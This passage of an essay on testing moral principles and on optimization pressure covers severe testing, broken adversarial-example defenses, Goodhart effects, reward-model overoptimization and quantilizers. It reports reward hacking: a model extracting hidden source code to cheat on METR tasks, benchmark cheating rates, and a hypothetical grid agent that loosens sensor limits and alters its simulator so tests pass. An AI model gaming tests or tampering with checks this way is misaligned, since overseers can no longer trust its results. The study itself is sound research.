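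A tester who calibrated the first agent on the course defenses would estimate its detection rate at 75%, so survival would lower a 50% prior probability of a flaw to 20%. At the agent's actual rate on real code, survival would lower that probability only to about 47%. She would also have picked the agent that does worse on real code. Both models are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current finders can do, but the reversal in their ranking is a good reason to calibrate on natural flaws where possible.

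For moral principles, a tester can find natural flaws in principles that some philosophers defended and others later refuted. But a language model was probably trained on the refutations, so it could score well by reproducing them. Flaws that people discovered after the model's training data ended would make a better test.

### Corroboration and severe testing

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should try hard to refute their theories, and that a theory is corroborated if it withstands serious attempts. In his view, corroboration describes how the theory has done in its tests so far and does not make the theory probable. *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018) summarizes this view as "Corroboration not confirmation".

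The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2006) objects that Popper's recommendation of theories that have survived severe criticism is no help, because he did not show that any method of testing is severe. As Rubin (2025) states her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test when it would very probably not have passed, or not passed so well, if it were false. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) adds that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

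By this standard, a search that finds 18 of 20 planted flaws tests a principle fairly severely for flaws of the same kinds. But a search through ten thousand variations on deceit would not severely test it for flaws involving manufactured consent. Mayo (2021) accepts a similar limit in physics. Observations of starlight during an eclipse tested Einstein's law of gravity, but several rival theories imply the same law, so the observations did not severely test his whole theory against them. Likewise, if every case in a search concerns medicine, a principle that covers only medical consent would survive as well as the general one.

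A claim can be well tested and still improbable. In the planted-flaw example, the search is equally severe whether the principle had a 50% or a 95% chance of being flawed beforehand, but the chance that it is flawed after surviving the search is 9% in the first case and 66% in the second. Severity is easier to agree on because it doesn't require a prior, but an engineer deciding whether to use the principle also needs the probability that it is flawed.

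### Image classifiers that survived weak attacks

Research on adversarial examples shows how much a better search can change the results. Here, P(x) is the program's label for an image and M(x) is the correct label. Researchers can be much surer of M(x) than a moral tester can, because an altered photograph of a cat still plainly shows a cat.

Most attacks calculate a gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would affect the program's error. They adjust the pixels accordingly and repeat. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient missing, random or useless. Attacks that followed the gradient failed even though adversarial images still existed. Athalye and colleagues used new attacks to break six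 of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

| Defense | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Recoding the pixel colors and training on adversarial images | 80% | 30% |
| Replacing the image with a similar, more typical one | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the first defense had considered an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues approximated it by averaging over a sample of the choices. The recoding in the second defense made that defense weaker, because training on adversarial images alone kept accuracy at about 50%. That simpler method, adversarial training, was one of the two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not show to be weaker than claimed.

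They also list signs that an attack is weaker than it looks, and some of these apply to moral searches. Random sampling should not find failures that a directed search misses. Allowing larger changes to the image should produce more failures, just as widening the space of cases should produce more counterexamples. If either of these does not hold, the finder is probably stuck. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some weak attacks show none of the signs, so a search that passes these checks may still be weak.

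Later defenses often failed too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers re-tested thirteen defenses published between 2018 and 2020 and could break them all. It concludes that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. The same error has reappeared in work on privacy, where defenses are supposed to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), attacks adapted to these defenses recover substantially more information against most of them. Another evaluator can also give the same reconstructed images very different privacy scores, so the evaluator was part of the problem too.

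Defenses have improved, however. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, adversarial training kept accuracy at 47% in the 2018 tests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust model in a public catalog, under a standard combination of four attacks. That model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. A principle patched many times against strange cases may similarly do worse on everyday ones, so the tester should check those too.

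Whether a classifier withstands a search still depends on which attack researchers use and what kind of change they allow. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier of larger photographs that kept 48.4% accuracy under one common attack and 42.4% under the standard combination of attacks. Athalye and colleagues note that training on one kind of distortion gives only limited protection against others, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing several kinds finds worst cases that testing only one kind misses.

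A moral finder has no gradient to follow and can't instantly check its results, so it is probably a weaker searcher than these attacks, and its failure to find a counterexample should count for less. The precedent is most relevant when someone has repeatedly patched a principle against one finder, because the patches may have stopped that finder without removing the underlying flaw. Athalye and colleagues recommend a final attack designed with full knowledge of the finished defense. For a moral principle, the equivalent is a search by a new finder that has read the final wording.

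### What survival shows about morality

Even a strong search compares the principle's verdict P(x) only with the judges' verdict J(x), so the most cautious conclusion from finding no counterexample is that the principle agrees with one group's intuitions. That group may be narrow, such as copies of one language model or graduate students from one department. Repeating the search with different judges would show whether the principle fits their verdicts too.

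Many philosophers would hope for more and would appeal to reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgments, which are those they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for principles that fit these judgments, and revise the principles or the judgments until the two agree. In the narrow version, the initial judgments change very little. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls reflective equilibrium the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

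A search for counterexamples supplies cases but not rival principles. Two principles could survive the same search and still disagree about cases that nobody proposed. Survival alone therefore brings a principle no further than narrow reflective equilibrium.

The method's rules about which judgments count can also make it easier for a principle to survive. Rawls allowed people to discard judgments they make with hesitation. People probably hesitate most over hard cases, and a principle cannot fail on a case that has no verdict. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection has begun. A tester who discards hesitant verdicts should at least report how many.

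Revising judgments creates a similar difficulty. After months of working with the consent principle, a judge may stop seeing anything wrong with taking the ornament. She may have learned something, or she may have adopted the principle's error. Either way, P(x) and J(x) now agree. Some philosophers propose using the public's verdicts on cases, because philosophers' own verdicts are rarely independent of their principles. A search can use judges who haven't worked with the principle for the same reason.

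Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think a person's initial confidence in a moral belief indicates its credibility. If it doesn't, reflective equilibrium might produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath add that someone could hold, as a considered judgment, that killing at random is morally required.

Defenders such as T. M. Scanlon reply that the justification comes mainly from the process. A person who has compared her beliefs with a wide range of principles and arguments usually has a more credible view than someone who has not. Filtering out bad judgments in advance would also require moral and epistemological assumptions that are open to dispute. The believer in random killing is like a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may also follow the usual procedures and reach absurd conclusions without discrediting science.

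These replies support the claim that a principle is better justified after a good search than before it. They do not show that the principle is true, or how close to the truth it is likely to be. Planted flaws cannot show this either, because a tester can plant only flaws that somebody already recognizes. The 9% in the earlier example therefore applies only to flaws that people can recognize.

Peter Singer argued in 2005 that people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge, but accept diverting a trolley, because humans evolved strong emotional reactions to the kinds of violence that were possible a million years ago. In his view, how long a method of killing has existed has no moral importance, so a moral theory should not have to fit these reactions. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium answer that the method can take his argument into account and revise or exclude the suspect judgments.

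Singer finds this answer close to vacuous, since a method that absorbs every criticism gives little guidance. McPherson also rejects the method, arguing in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that it is highly implausible and cannot do what people want a moral methodology to do. Scanlon largely accepts that the method is empty but thinks this is less damaging than it seems. People who use the method still may not treat a class of judgments as justified, or exclude one, before reflection begins. That restriction conflicts with a view Singer defended in 1974, that a theory correctly derived from self-evident premises is true no matter how many intuitions it contradicts.

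A tester who has not settled this dispute can analyze the results twice, once with all the verdicts and once without those that Singer would distrust. The case of the deceived volunteers would probably count against the original consent principle both times, since the verdict on it does not rest on a gut reaction. If a principle survives only in the second analysis, the case for it depends on Singer's theory about which verdicts to ignore.

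Two panels that reflect carefully may still disagree, with one clearing the repaired consent principle and the other rejecting it because of the ornament. Scanlon advises tracing where they diverged, whether in their first verdicts, their later revisions or the principles they considered. This may reveal a mistake. If it doesn't, Scanlon would allow that both positions may be equally justified, and the designer could not then treat the first panel's verdict as showing that the principle is true.

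## Telling a counterexample from an optimizer that steers toward it

If Pettigrew is right about the ornament, the repaired consent principle has a counterexample. But a program following the principle won't necessarily make people too generous for their own good. For example, ornaments are no use to a program that recruits volunteers for drug trials.

An engineer who learns of a counterexample has to keep three claims apart:

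- **Existence:** somewhere in the case space, the principle gives the wrong verdict.
- **Frequency:** such cases make up some share of what happens when nobody is optimizing.
- **Steering:** an optimizer makes that share larger.

A directed search can show that a counterexample exists, and random sampling can estimate how common counterexamples are. Neither method shows whether an optimizer is steering toward them, because that depends on the optimizer's objective. Suppose a hospital uses the original consent principle, under which a signature is enough for consent, and tries three ways of recruiting volunteers. The numbers in this example are invented.

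| Who recruits | Signers misled about the risks |
|---|---|
| Nurses on a fixed salary | 1 in 500 |
| A program rewarded for each signature | 1 in 5 |
| A program rewarded for each signer who can correctly describe the risks a week later | 1 in 2,000 |

The case of the deceived volunteer refutes the principle in all three rows, but only the program rewarded for signatures steers toward it. The program rewarded for understanding steers away from it. An optimizer steers toward a case where the principle fails only if it can bring the case about, its search reaches the case, and the case scores better than the alternatives.

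A frequency of zero is no guarantee of safety either, since an optimizer might still create the population trained to say yes.

### A rare output with the highest score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses a small example to show how steering can arise from a measure that normally works well. A language model gives one of three outputs. Each output has a true acceptability and a score for a spurious feature, which people tend to reward although it doesn't make an output acceptable. The proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% spurious feature.

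| Output | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

We could think of these as three consent forms. Form A explains the risks plainly, form B is terse, and form C hides the risks behind a warm, reassuring tone.

The proxy gives its highest score to the worst output, even though it correlates well with true acceptability (about 0.88) on the model's ordinary outputs. True acceptability averages 0.743 when the model chooses at random, but is 0.4 when a system always picks the output with the highest proxy score.

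Optimization strength can also vary between these extremes. For example, the system might draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score, in which case it keeps C whenever C is among them.

| Outputs drawn | Chance that the system keeps C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

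A little optimization helps, because the system mostly picks A over B. The average is highest at four draws, and from 19 draws onward the system does worse than random choice. But C becomes more common from the start, even while the average is improving.

Lowering C's spurious feature from 1.0 to 0.9 removes the steering, because C's proxy score falls from 0.64 to 0.60, just below A's. C is as bad as before and the model produces it just as often, but with ten draws the system now keeps it only about 0.04% of the time. A finder would report C as a failure in both versions.

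Gans uses the example to describe training, where a developer shifts a model toward high-scoring outputs and a penalty limits how far it moves from its original behavior. The weaker the penalty, the more the model's outputs concentrate on C, and their average true acceptability approaches 0.4.

### Edge instantiation

In Gans's example, C wins because its spurious feature is at the maximum, which makes it a simple case of edge instantiation. Yudkowsky illustrates edge instantiation with Bill Hibbard's proposal to train AIs to recognize smiles from pictures and give them the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring result would be an enormous number of molecule-sized smiley faces.

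This happens because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unmentioned features to extreme values. If only the number of smiles counts, each smile should be as small as possible. Vague wording alone would not produce this result. A system that picked at random among things that look like smiles might choose an odd one, but a maximizer reliably chooses the kind it can make in the greatest number.

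A program that maximizes the number of signatures would similarly tend to make each one as easy to get as possible. It could divide a year-long trial into thousands of tiny procedures and ask a volunteer to click to consent to each one, instead of asking her to consent once to the whole trial. She would soon stop reading. A philosopher testing the consent principle would probably not think of this case, because it is interesting only if the goal is to maximize the number of clicks.

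Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about most goals that people might write down for advanced agents. The hypothesis depends on human values being too complex for a simple formula to capture. If a goal included everything people cared about, its highest-scoring outcome might be extreme but would not be bad.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimization can make a proxy diverge from the goal it stands for. In these examples, the proxy is the share of people who consent to a proposal, and the goal is to treat people as they are entitled to be treated.

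| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the largest errors in the proxy. | A hospital polls 20 patients about each of 50 proposed trials and runs the most popular one. Part of its lead was luck. |
| Extremal | The highest scores come from conditions unlike those in which the proxy worked. | Wider agreement is usually a good sign, but a whole town agrees to a proposal because its people are afraid to refuse. |
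| Causal | Someone acts on the proxy or its causes in a way that breaks the link with the goal. | Patients who understand a treatment usually sign, so a clinic prints forms with the consent box already ticked. |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. | A regulator favors trials with high consent rates, so a company lends money to potential volunteers before asking them. |

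Regressional effects are unavoidable with an inexact proxy, but they are the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the team improves, but by less than their height suggests. Someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for this, and a tester can correct a judge's severity ratings in the same way. If the errors are independent of the goal and normally distributed, a higher score still means a better result on average.

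With extremal effects, a higher score can mean a worse result, and these effects are harder to foresee because the change may be sudden. For example, a hospital could study a thousand ordinary proposals and learn nothing about the frightened town.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. The hospital only chooses among existing proposals, so it raises the share of bad ones among those it carries out without creating any. Causal effects require someone to intervene, and adversarial ones require a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A tester who only reranks existing cases would miss the equivalent for consent, such as a firm that creates debts to collect signatures.

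### Filter, constraint or goal

How much steering a principle produces also depends on how it is used. Gans's three outputs can illustrate this if a score of at least 0.6 counts as passing.

| Use of the proxy | What the system chooses | How often it chooses C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any output, at random | 2% | 0.743 |
| Filter | The first random output that passes | 3.9% | 0.880 |
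| Constraint | Whichever passing output best serves another goal | 0% or 100% | 0.9 or 0.4 |
| Goal | The output with the highest score | 100% | 0.4 |

Used as a filter, the proxy removes B, which leaves A and the occasional C. The rate of C nearly doubles, but the average is much better than without the filter and more than twice what the system gets by maximizing the same proxy. The filter works only because whatever proposes the outputs ignores it. If a hospital's ethics board checks for signatures, and recruiters earn a bonus for each trial the board approves, the recruiters will start designing trials to pass the check.

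When the proxy is a constraint, the choice between A and C depends on the other goal. If that goal is to save paper and the plain form is shorter, the system always picks A. If the goal is to fill places quickly and the reassuring form works faster, it always picks C. So nobody can tell how dangerous a constraint is from its wording alone. Forbidding C may not help much, because the system may move to the nearest unblocked strategy.

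When an agent's goal is to satisfy a moral principle, it may keep optimizing even after it has satisfied the principle completely. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that gets the maximum score once a cauldron holds four buckets of water. It may keep refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Similarly, an agent that wants everyone affected to consent could raise its chance of success by making it slightly harder for the last doubtful person to refuse.

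Gans recommends choosing among the outputs of an unmodified model when the criteria may change later, and training the criteria into the model when only a few draws are possible. Choosing among outputs is more flexible, but the results for 100 draws show that it does not protect against a bad proxy.

### Measurements in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model to score highly on it. Overoptimization occurs when they optimize so much that the answers get worse.

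Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and tracked the gold model's score.

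The gold score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of many answers, it followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The number α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 draws and then tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a slower decline.

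Larger reward models made the decline gentler, and more training data generally helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, though the researchers tried only two sizes. They attributed the decline mainly to extremal effects, because regressional effects with well-behaved errors would have let the gold score keep rising. They did not expect adversarial effects, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

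Here, the proxy is P and the gold model stands in for the judge J. The experiment shows that optimization can make P and J diverge. It does not measure the gap between J and M, because the gold model's mistakes counted as correct.

The more recent *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar decline in models tuned directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The decline sometimes begins before the model has gone through the training data once. In methods that do use a reward model, retraining it on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

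The review also describes a simple case of steering. People tend to rate longer answers more highly, partly because complex answers are hard to evaluate and length looks like thoroughness. Models optimized on these ratings produce increasingly long answers during training, padded with repetition and empty phrases. Padded answers existed before anyone trained a model, but here they become more common as optimization increases.

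The review goes too far when it calls the eventual decline a "structural guarantee". In Gans's example with the slightly lower score for C, the proxy is imperfect, yet maximizing it picks the best output.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Failures can be frequent enough to make a measurement unusable. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reported in June on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using disallowed strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

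| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The test score is a proxy for ability, and the two differ when the model cheats.

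These results show that cheating occurs and that it was frequent under METR's conditions. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The results do not show that optimization caused the cheating, because METR did not test a version of the model with less training. METR also notes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

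### A test for steering

To test for steering, a researcher keeps the principle and the cases fixed, changes only the strength of optimization or the goal, and checks whether failures become more common than in an unoptimized baseline.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a similar comparison to define reward hacking. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward when a baseline system acts, and the optimized system must earn less true reward than the baseline. In its traffic control example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

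The definition of reward hacking detects a loss in average acceptability, but an optimizer can steer toward a counterexample without causing such a loss. With ten draws in Gans's example, the system chooses C nine times as often as the baseline does, but average acceptability is still higher than the baseline's, so this does not count as reward hacking. It would count from 19 draws onward. For a moral principle, the increase in C matters even before then, because treating most volunteers better does not make up for deceiving the rest. A tester should therefore track the failure rate as well as the average.

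Several experiments compare language models that have had more and less optimization. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring substantially more often. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small models on a task they could cheat at, then tested them on other programming problems. One model's cheating rate was 3% after learning from examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. Another's rose from 4% to 41% over both stages, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

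Changing an optimizer's goal can matter as much as changing its strength. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks with reinforcement learning on tasks that researchers had deliberately made easy to cheat at. The table shows how often two models then cheated on a separate set of coding problems. One model's earlier training had used assigned rules, and the other's had used rules grounded in values.

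| Earlier training | Cheating after ordinary tasks | Cheating after tasks made easy to cheat at |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules grounded in values | 6.4% | 13% |

On another set of problems, training on ordinary tasks reduced cheating below its starting rate in both models, so reinforcement learning does not always steer a model toward failures, even when it has the opportunity to cheat.

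Outsiders can rarely run this test on the most advanced systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of reward optimization. Its researchers trained smaller open models instead.

For the consent principle, a hospital could run the test on a program that writes recruitment forms:

1. The program writes forms, and the hospital picks some at random as a baseline.
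2. For each level of optimization, the program writes batches of 4, 16 or 64 forms, and the hospital keeps the form in each batch that simulated volunteers sign most often.
3. Judges who do not know how the hospital picked a form decide whether it misleads people.
4. The hospital repeats the selection with a different goal, such as how many simulated volunteers can describe the risks afterwards.

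If misleading forms are equally common at every level, the test has found a counterexample but no steering. If they become more common when the hospital selects for signatures but not when it selects for understanding, selecting for signatures is causing the increase, and changing that goal may help more than patching the principle.

A form selected because it persuades volunteers may also persuade the judges, so the measured rate of misleading forms could stay flat while the true rate rises. Judges should therefore compare each form with the facts about the trial instead of relying on their impression of the form.

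A flat result also applies only to the strengths tested. Suppose one form in 10,000 is misleading and gets the most signatures. With batches of 64, it would be selected about 0.6% of the time, which a small test could easily miss. With batches of 10,000, it would be selected about 63% of the time. Because the hospital only selects among forms, the test also cannot show what the program would do if it could lend the volunteers money.

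## Deciding whether a principle that fails only in extreme cases is safe to optimize

A principle's failure rate in random samples predicts how often an optimizer's choices will fail only if the optimizer's cases resemble the sampled ones. For seat belts, the equivalent assumption is reasonable, because drivers do not seek out the rare collisions in which a belt traps them. But an optimizer will pick a rare failure if that option scores highest. Suppose a consent principle fails in about one case in a million, and a hospital uses a program that optimizes for consent. If the program compares ten million options, about ten of them will be failures, and any of these could score highest. The program may therefore wrong more than one volunteer in a million.

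The manager therefore needs to know what the principle recommends at the top of its own scale.

### Why moral theories separate at the extremes

Moral theories mostly agree about ordinary cases. For example, Ann might judge hospital policies by how happy they make people, Ben by whether people agreed to them, and Cara by whether they leave people in charge of their own lives. All three would approve of treating a patient who wants treatment and object to robbing him.

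Now suppose the hospital can offer a drug that makes people permanently cheerful and willing to accept whatever anyone proposes. Everyone agrees to take it. Ann thinks offering it is close to the best possible policy, Ben has no objection, and Cara thinks it is one of the worst. The utility monster divides moral theories in a similar way.

People learn moral words largely from ordinary cases, which fit all three views. Someone may never have had to find out which view she holds, or may hold parts of each. Her verdicts are then least reliable in the cases an optimizer is most likely to produce. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people think, there is still a correct verdict on the drug, though she may have no good way to find it. If it does depend on people's moral outlook, that outlook may not determine a verdict.

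The disagreement between consent and welfare in Cara's objection to the drug is much worse than an ordinary imperfect correlation. Suppose that consent and welfare are both normally distributed across proposals, with a correlation of 0.9. Out of 1,000 proposals, the one with the highest consent score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for consent and 2.92 above it for welfare. That proposal probably isn't the best for welfare, but it is still excellent.

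### When a proxy fails in the tail

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe mathematically when optimization leads to a mild loss and when to a disaster. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. They represent optimization by considering only cases whose proxy score is above a threshold, then they keep raising the threshold. They distinguish four results.

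| Type | What happens to the goal as the proxy score rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it. |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero. |
| Weak | Its average stays below some level short of the maximum. |
| Strong | Its average falls to the minimum. |

The result depends largely on how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare quickly in a distribution with a light tail, such as the normal distribution. Human height is roughly normal, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are thousands of times as rich as the average.

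If the goal and the error are both normal and the goal varies more, pushing the proxy higher keeps improving the goal on average. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 4 and b = 1, the goal makes up about 80% of the proxy if c = 0 and about 71% if c = 1.

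Heavy-tailed errors can make a high score poor evidence of quality. Suppose a recruitment form has a one in a trillion chance of scoring 100 because it is exceptionally good, and a one in a million chance of scoring 100 because of an error. Almost every form that scores 100 does so because of an error. If errors are unrelated to quality, these forms are about as good as ordinary ones, so optimizing for the score wastes effort but does not make the outcome worse.

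A strong effect can occur when the largest errors coincide with the worst values of the goal. Pressure on volunteers might have this effect if the methods that most inflate the signature count also treat people worst. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal averages 1 before optimization but falls to an average of about (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹ at a high threshold m. Here η is the smallest possible error, and b now sets how quickly large errors become rare. With η = 1 and m = 100, the average is about 0.0001 when b is 3 and 0.000001 when b is 4.

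A larger b means a lighter tail, so in this example making extreme errors rarer makes the goal collapse faster, because a large error then occurs only when the goal is even lower. The example is artificial, but it shows that a tester can't judge a proxy's safety just from how rare its large errors are. She also has to know what else is true of the cases where they occur.

Ordinary cases reveal little about whether a principle is safe to optimize. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, and treats the strong Goodhart effect as a plausible default. It adds that even a perfectly stated goal would not remove the error, because training uses limited examples and computing power and so never produces a system that follows its goal exactly.

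The claim about locating the point may be too general. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a curve at low optimization strength, and it predicted the decline at much higher strength. But they had a gold model to supply the "true" score, while someone testing moral principles has only judges. It is also uncertain whether the strong effect is the default, because that depends on error distributions nobody has measured.

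### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its goal safe. The designer has preferences over outcomes but can't write them down exactly, so she gives the agent a proxy. The agent learns how the world works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The paper's term "contemporary value" refers to the best that a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary goal may rearrange everything around it to suit that goal, and the result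 is likely to be terrible. The paper calls the value of this result the "primordial value".

The designer sets a safety threshold between these two levels, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. The danger therefore comes from competence. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid with the goal of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get any change accepted.

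Forbidding these two tricks would leave too many others to list. The main theorem puts a lower bound on the information the proxy must carry about the designer's preferences:

bits needed ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, using the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. If v is the threshold and u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, then

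D = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the possibility that this outcome may turn out to be impossible. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and only one group will be attainable. The agent discovers which one, but the designer has to write the goal beforehand. She therefore needs a goal that usually ranks a safe outcome highest within each group, which takes about 1,000 times as much information as identifying one safe outcome.

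The bound varies enormously with the assumptions. These figures set the threshold v at 0.5.

| Value of u | Value of p | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 1,000 | About 1 kilobyte |
| One in a million | One in a billion | About 1 gigabyte |
| So low that identifying one safe outcome takes a terabyte | One in a billion | About 500 million terabytes |

The paper's estimates for the coding agent are close to the last row. An outcome there is a complete record of the agent's future observations, which could take terabytes to describe, and a contingency plan might have to cover millions or billions of such records. However, identifying a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick one out. The theorem is proven, but the claim that the required information is astronomical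 also depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. People generalize much better than that, so someone who knows that poisoning one town is bad can infer that poisoning another is bad too. A second theorem therefore allows outcomes to form clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent. The same formula holds, with p now the attainability of a cluster.

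The paper argues that clustering helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same conditions. This argument is convincing for narrow clusters. But if one broad cluster, such as "the grid carries on as before", is nearly always attainable, then p is close to 1 and the lower bound is small. In that case the theorem gives no reason to think that a safe goal is hard to write, though writing one may still be hard.

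### Which principles the theorem covers

The theorem applies to a goal that someone fixes in advance and that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. It also requires an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy. The paper says its results cover goals learned from human feedback or derived from a written constitution, but it acknowledges that a trained system with frozen parameters is not explicitly maximizing its goal when people use it. It leaves for future work whether such systems behave as if they were maximizing it.

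The theorem covers rankings of outcomes, such as a ranking by total happiness, but not principles about which acts are permissible. An agent could use the consent principle, for example, to reject a deceitful act without ranking any outcomes. But if a designer turns that principle into the goal of maximizing the number of signatures on file at the end of the year, the theorem covers that goal because it depends on outcomes.

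The theorem also doesn't cover goals that change during use. The designer could give feedback as the agent works, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The hospital's program might ask the ethics board before using any unfamiliar method. The designer then has less to specify in advance, but this takes up the board's time, and the program may still not recognize which methods it should ask about.

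### Limiting how hard the system optimizes

The paper's last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalized for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are really better than others, then some combination of proxy and optimization strength beats the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can communicate. The designer cannot learn from the theorem which proxy or strength to use.

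A more definite method is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how it works:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those that people would ordinarily take.
2. Rank the actions by expected proxy score.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

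With q = 1%, the system picks from the top 1% of trusted actions. No action is more than 100 times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so expected harm can rise at most 100-fold. If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of one in a million, the quantilizer's is at most one in 10,000. This holds whichever actions are harmful, so the designer doesn't need to know what the extreme cases look like.

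The earlier example with three consent forms shows what happens in between. Form C, which hides the risks, makes up 2% of the original forms and has the highest proxy score.

| Fraction q | Chance of form C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.880 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.800 |
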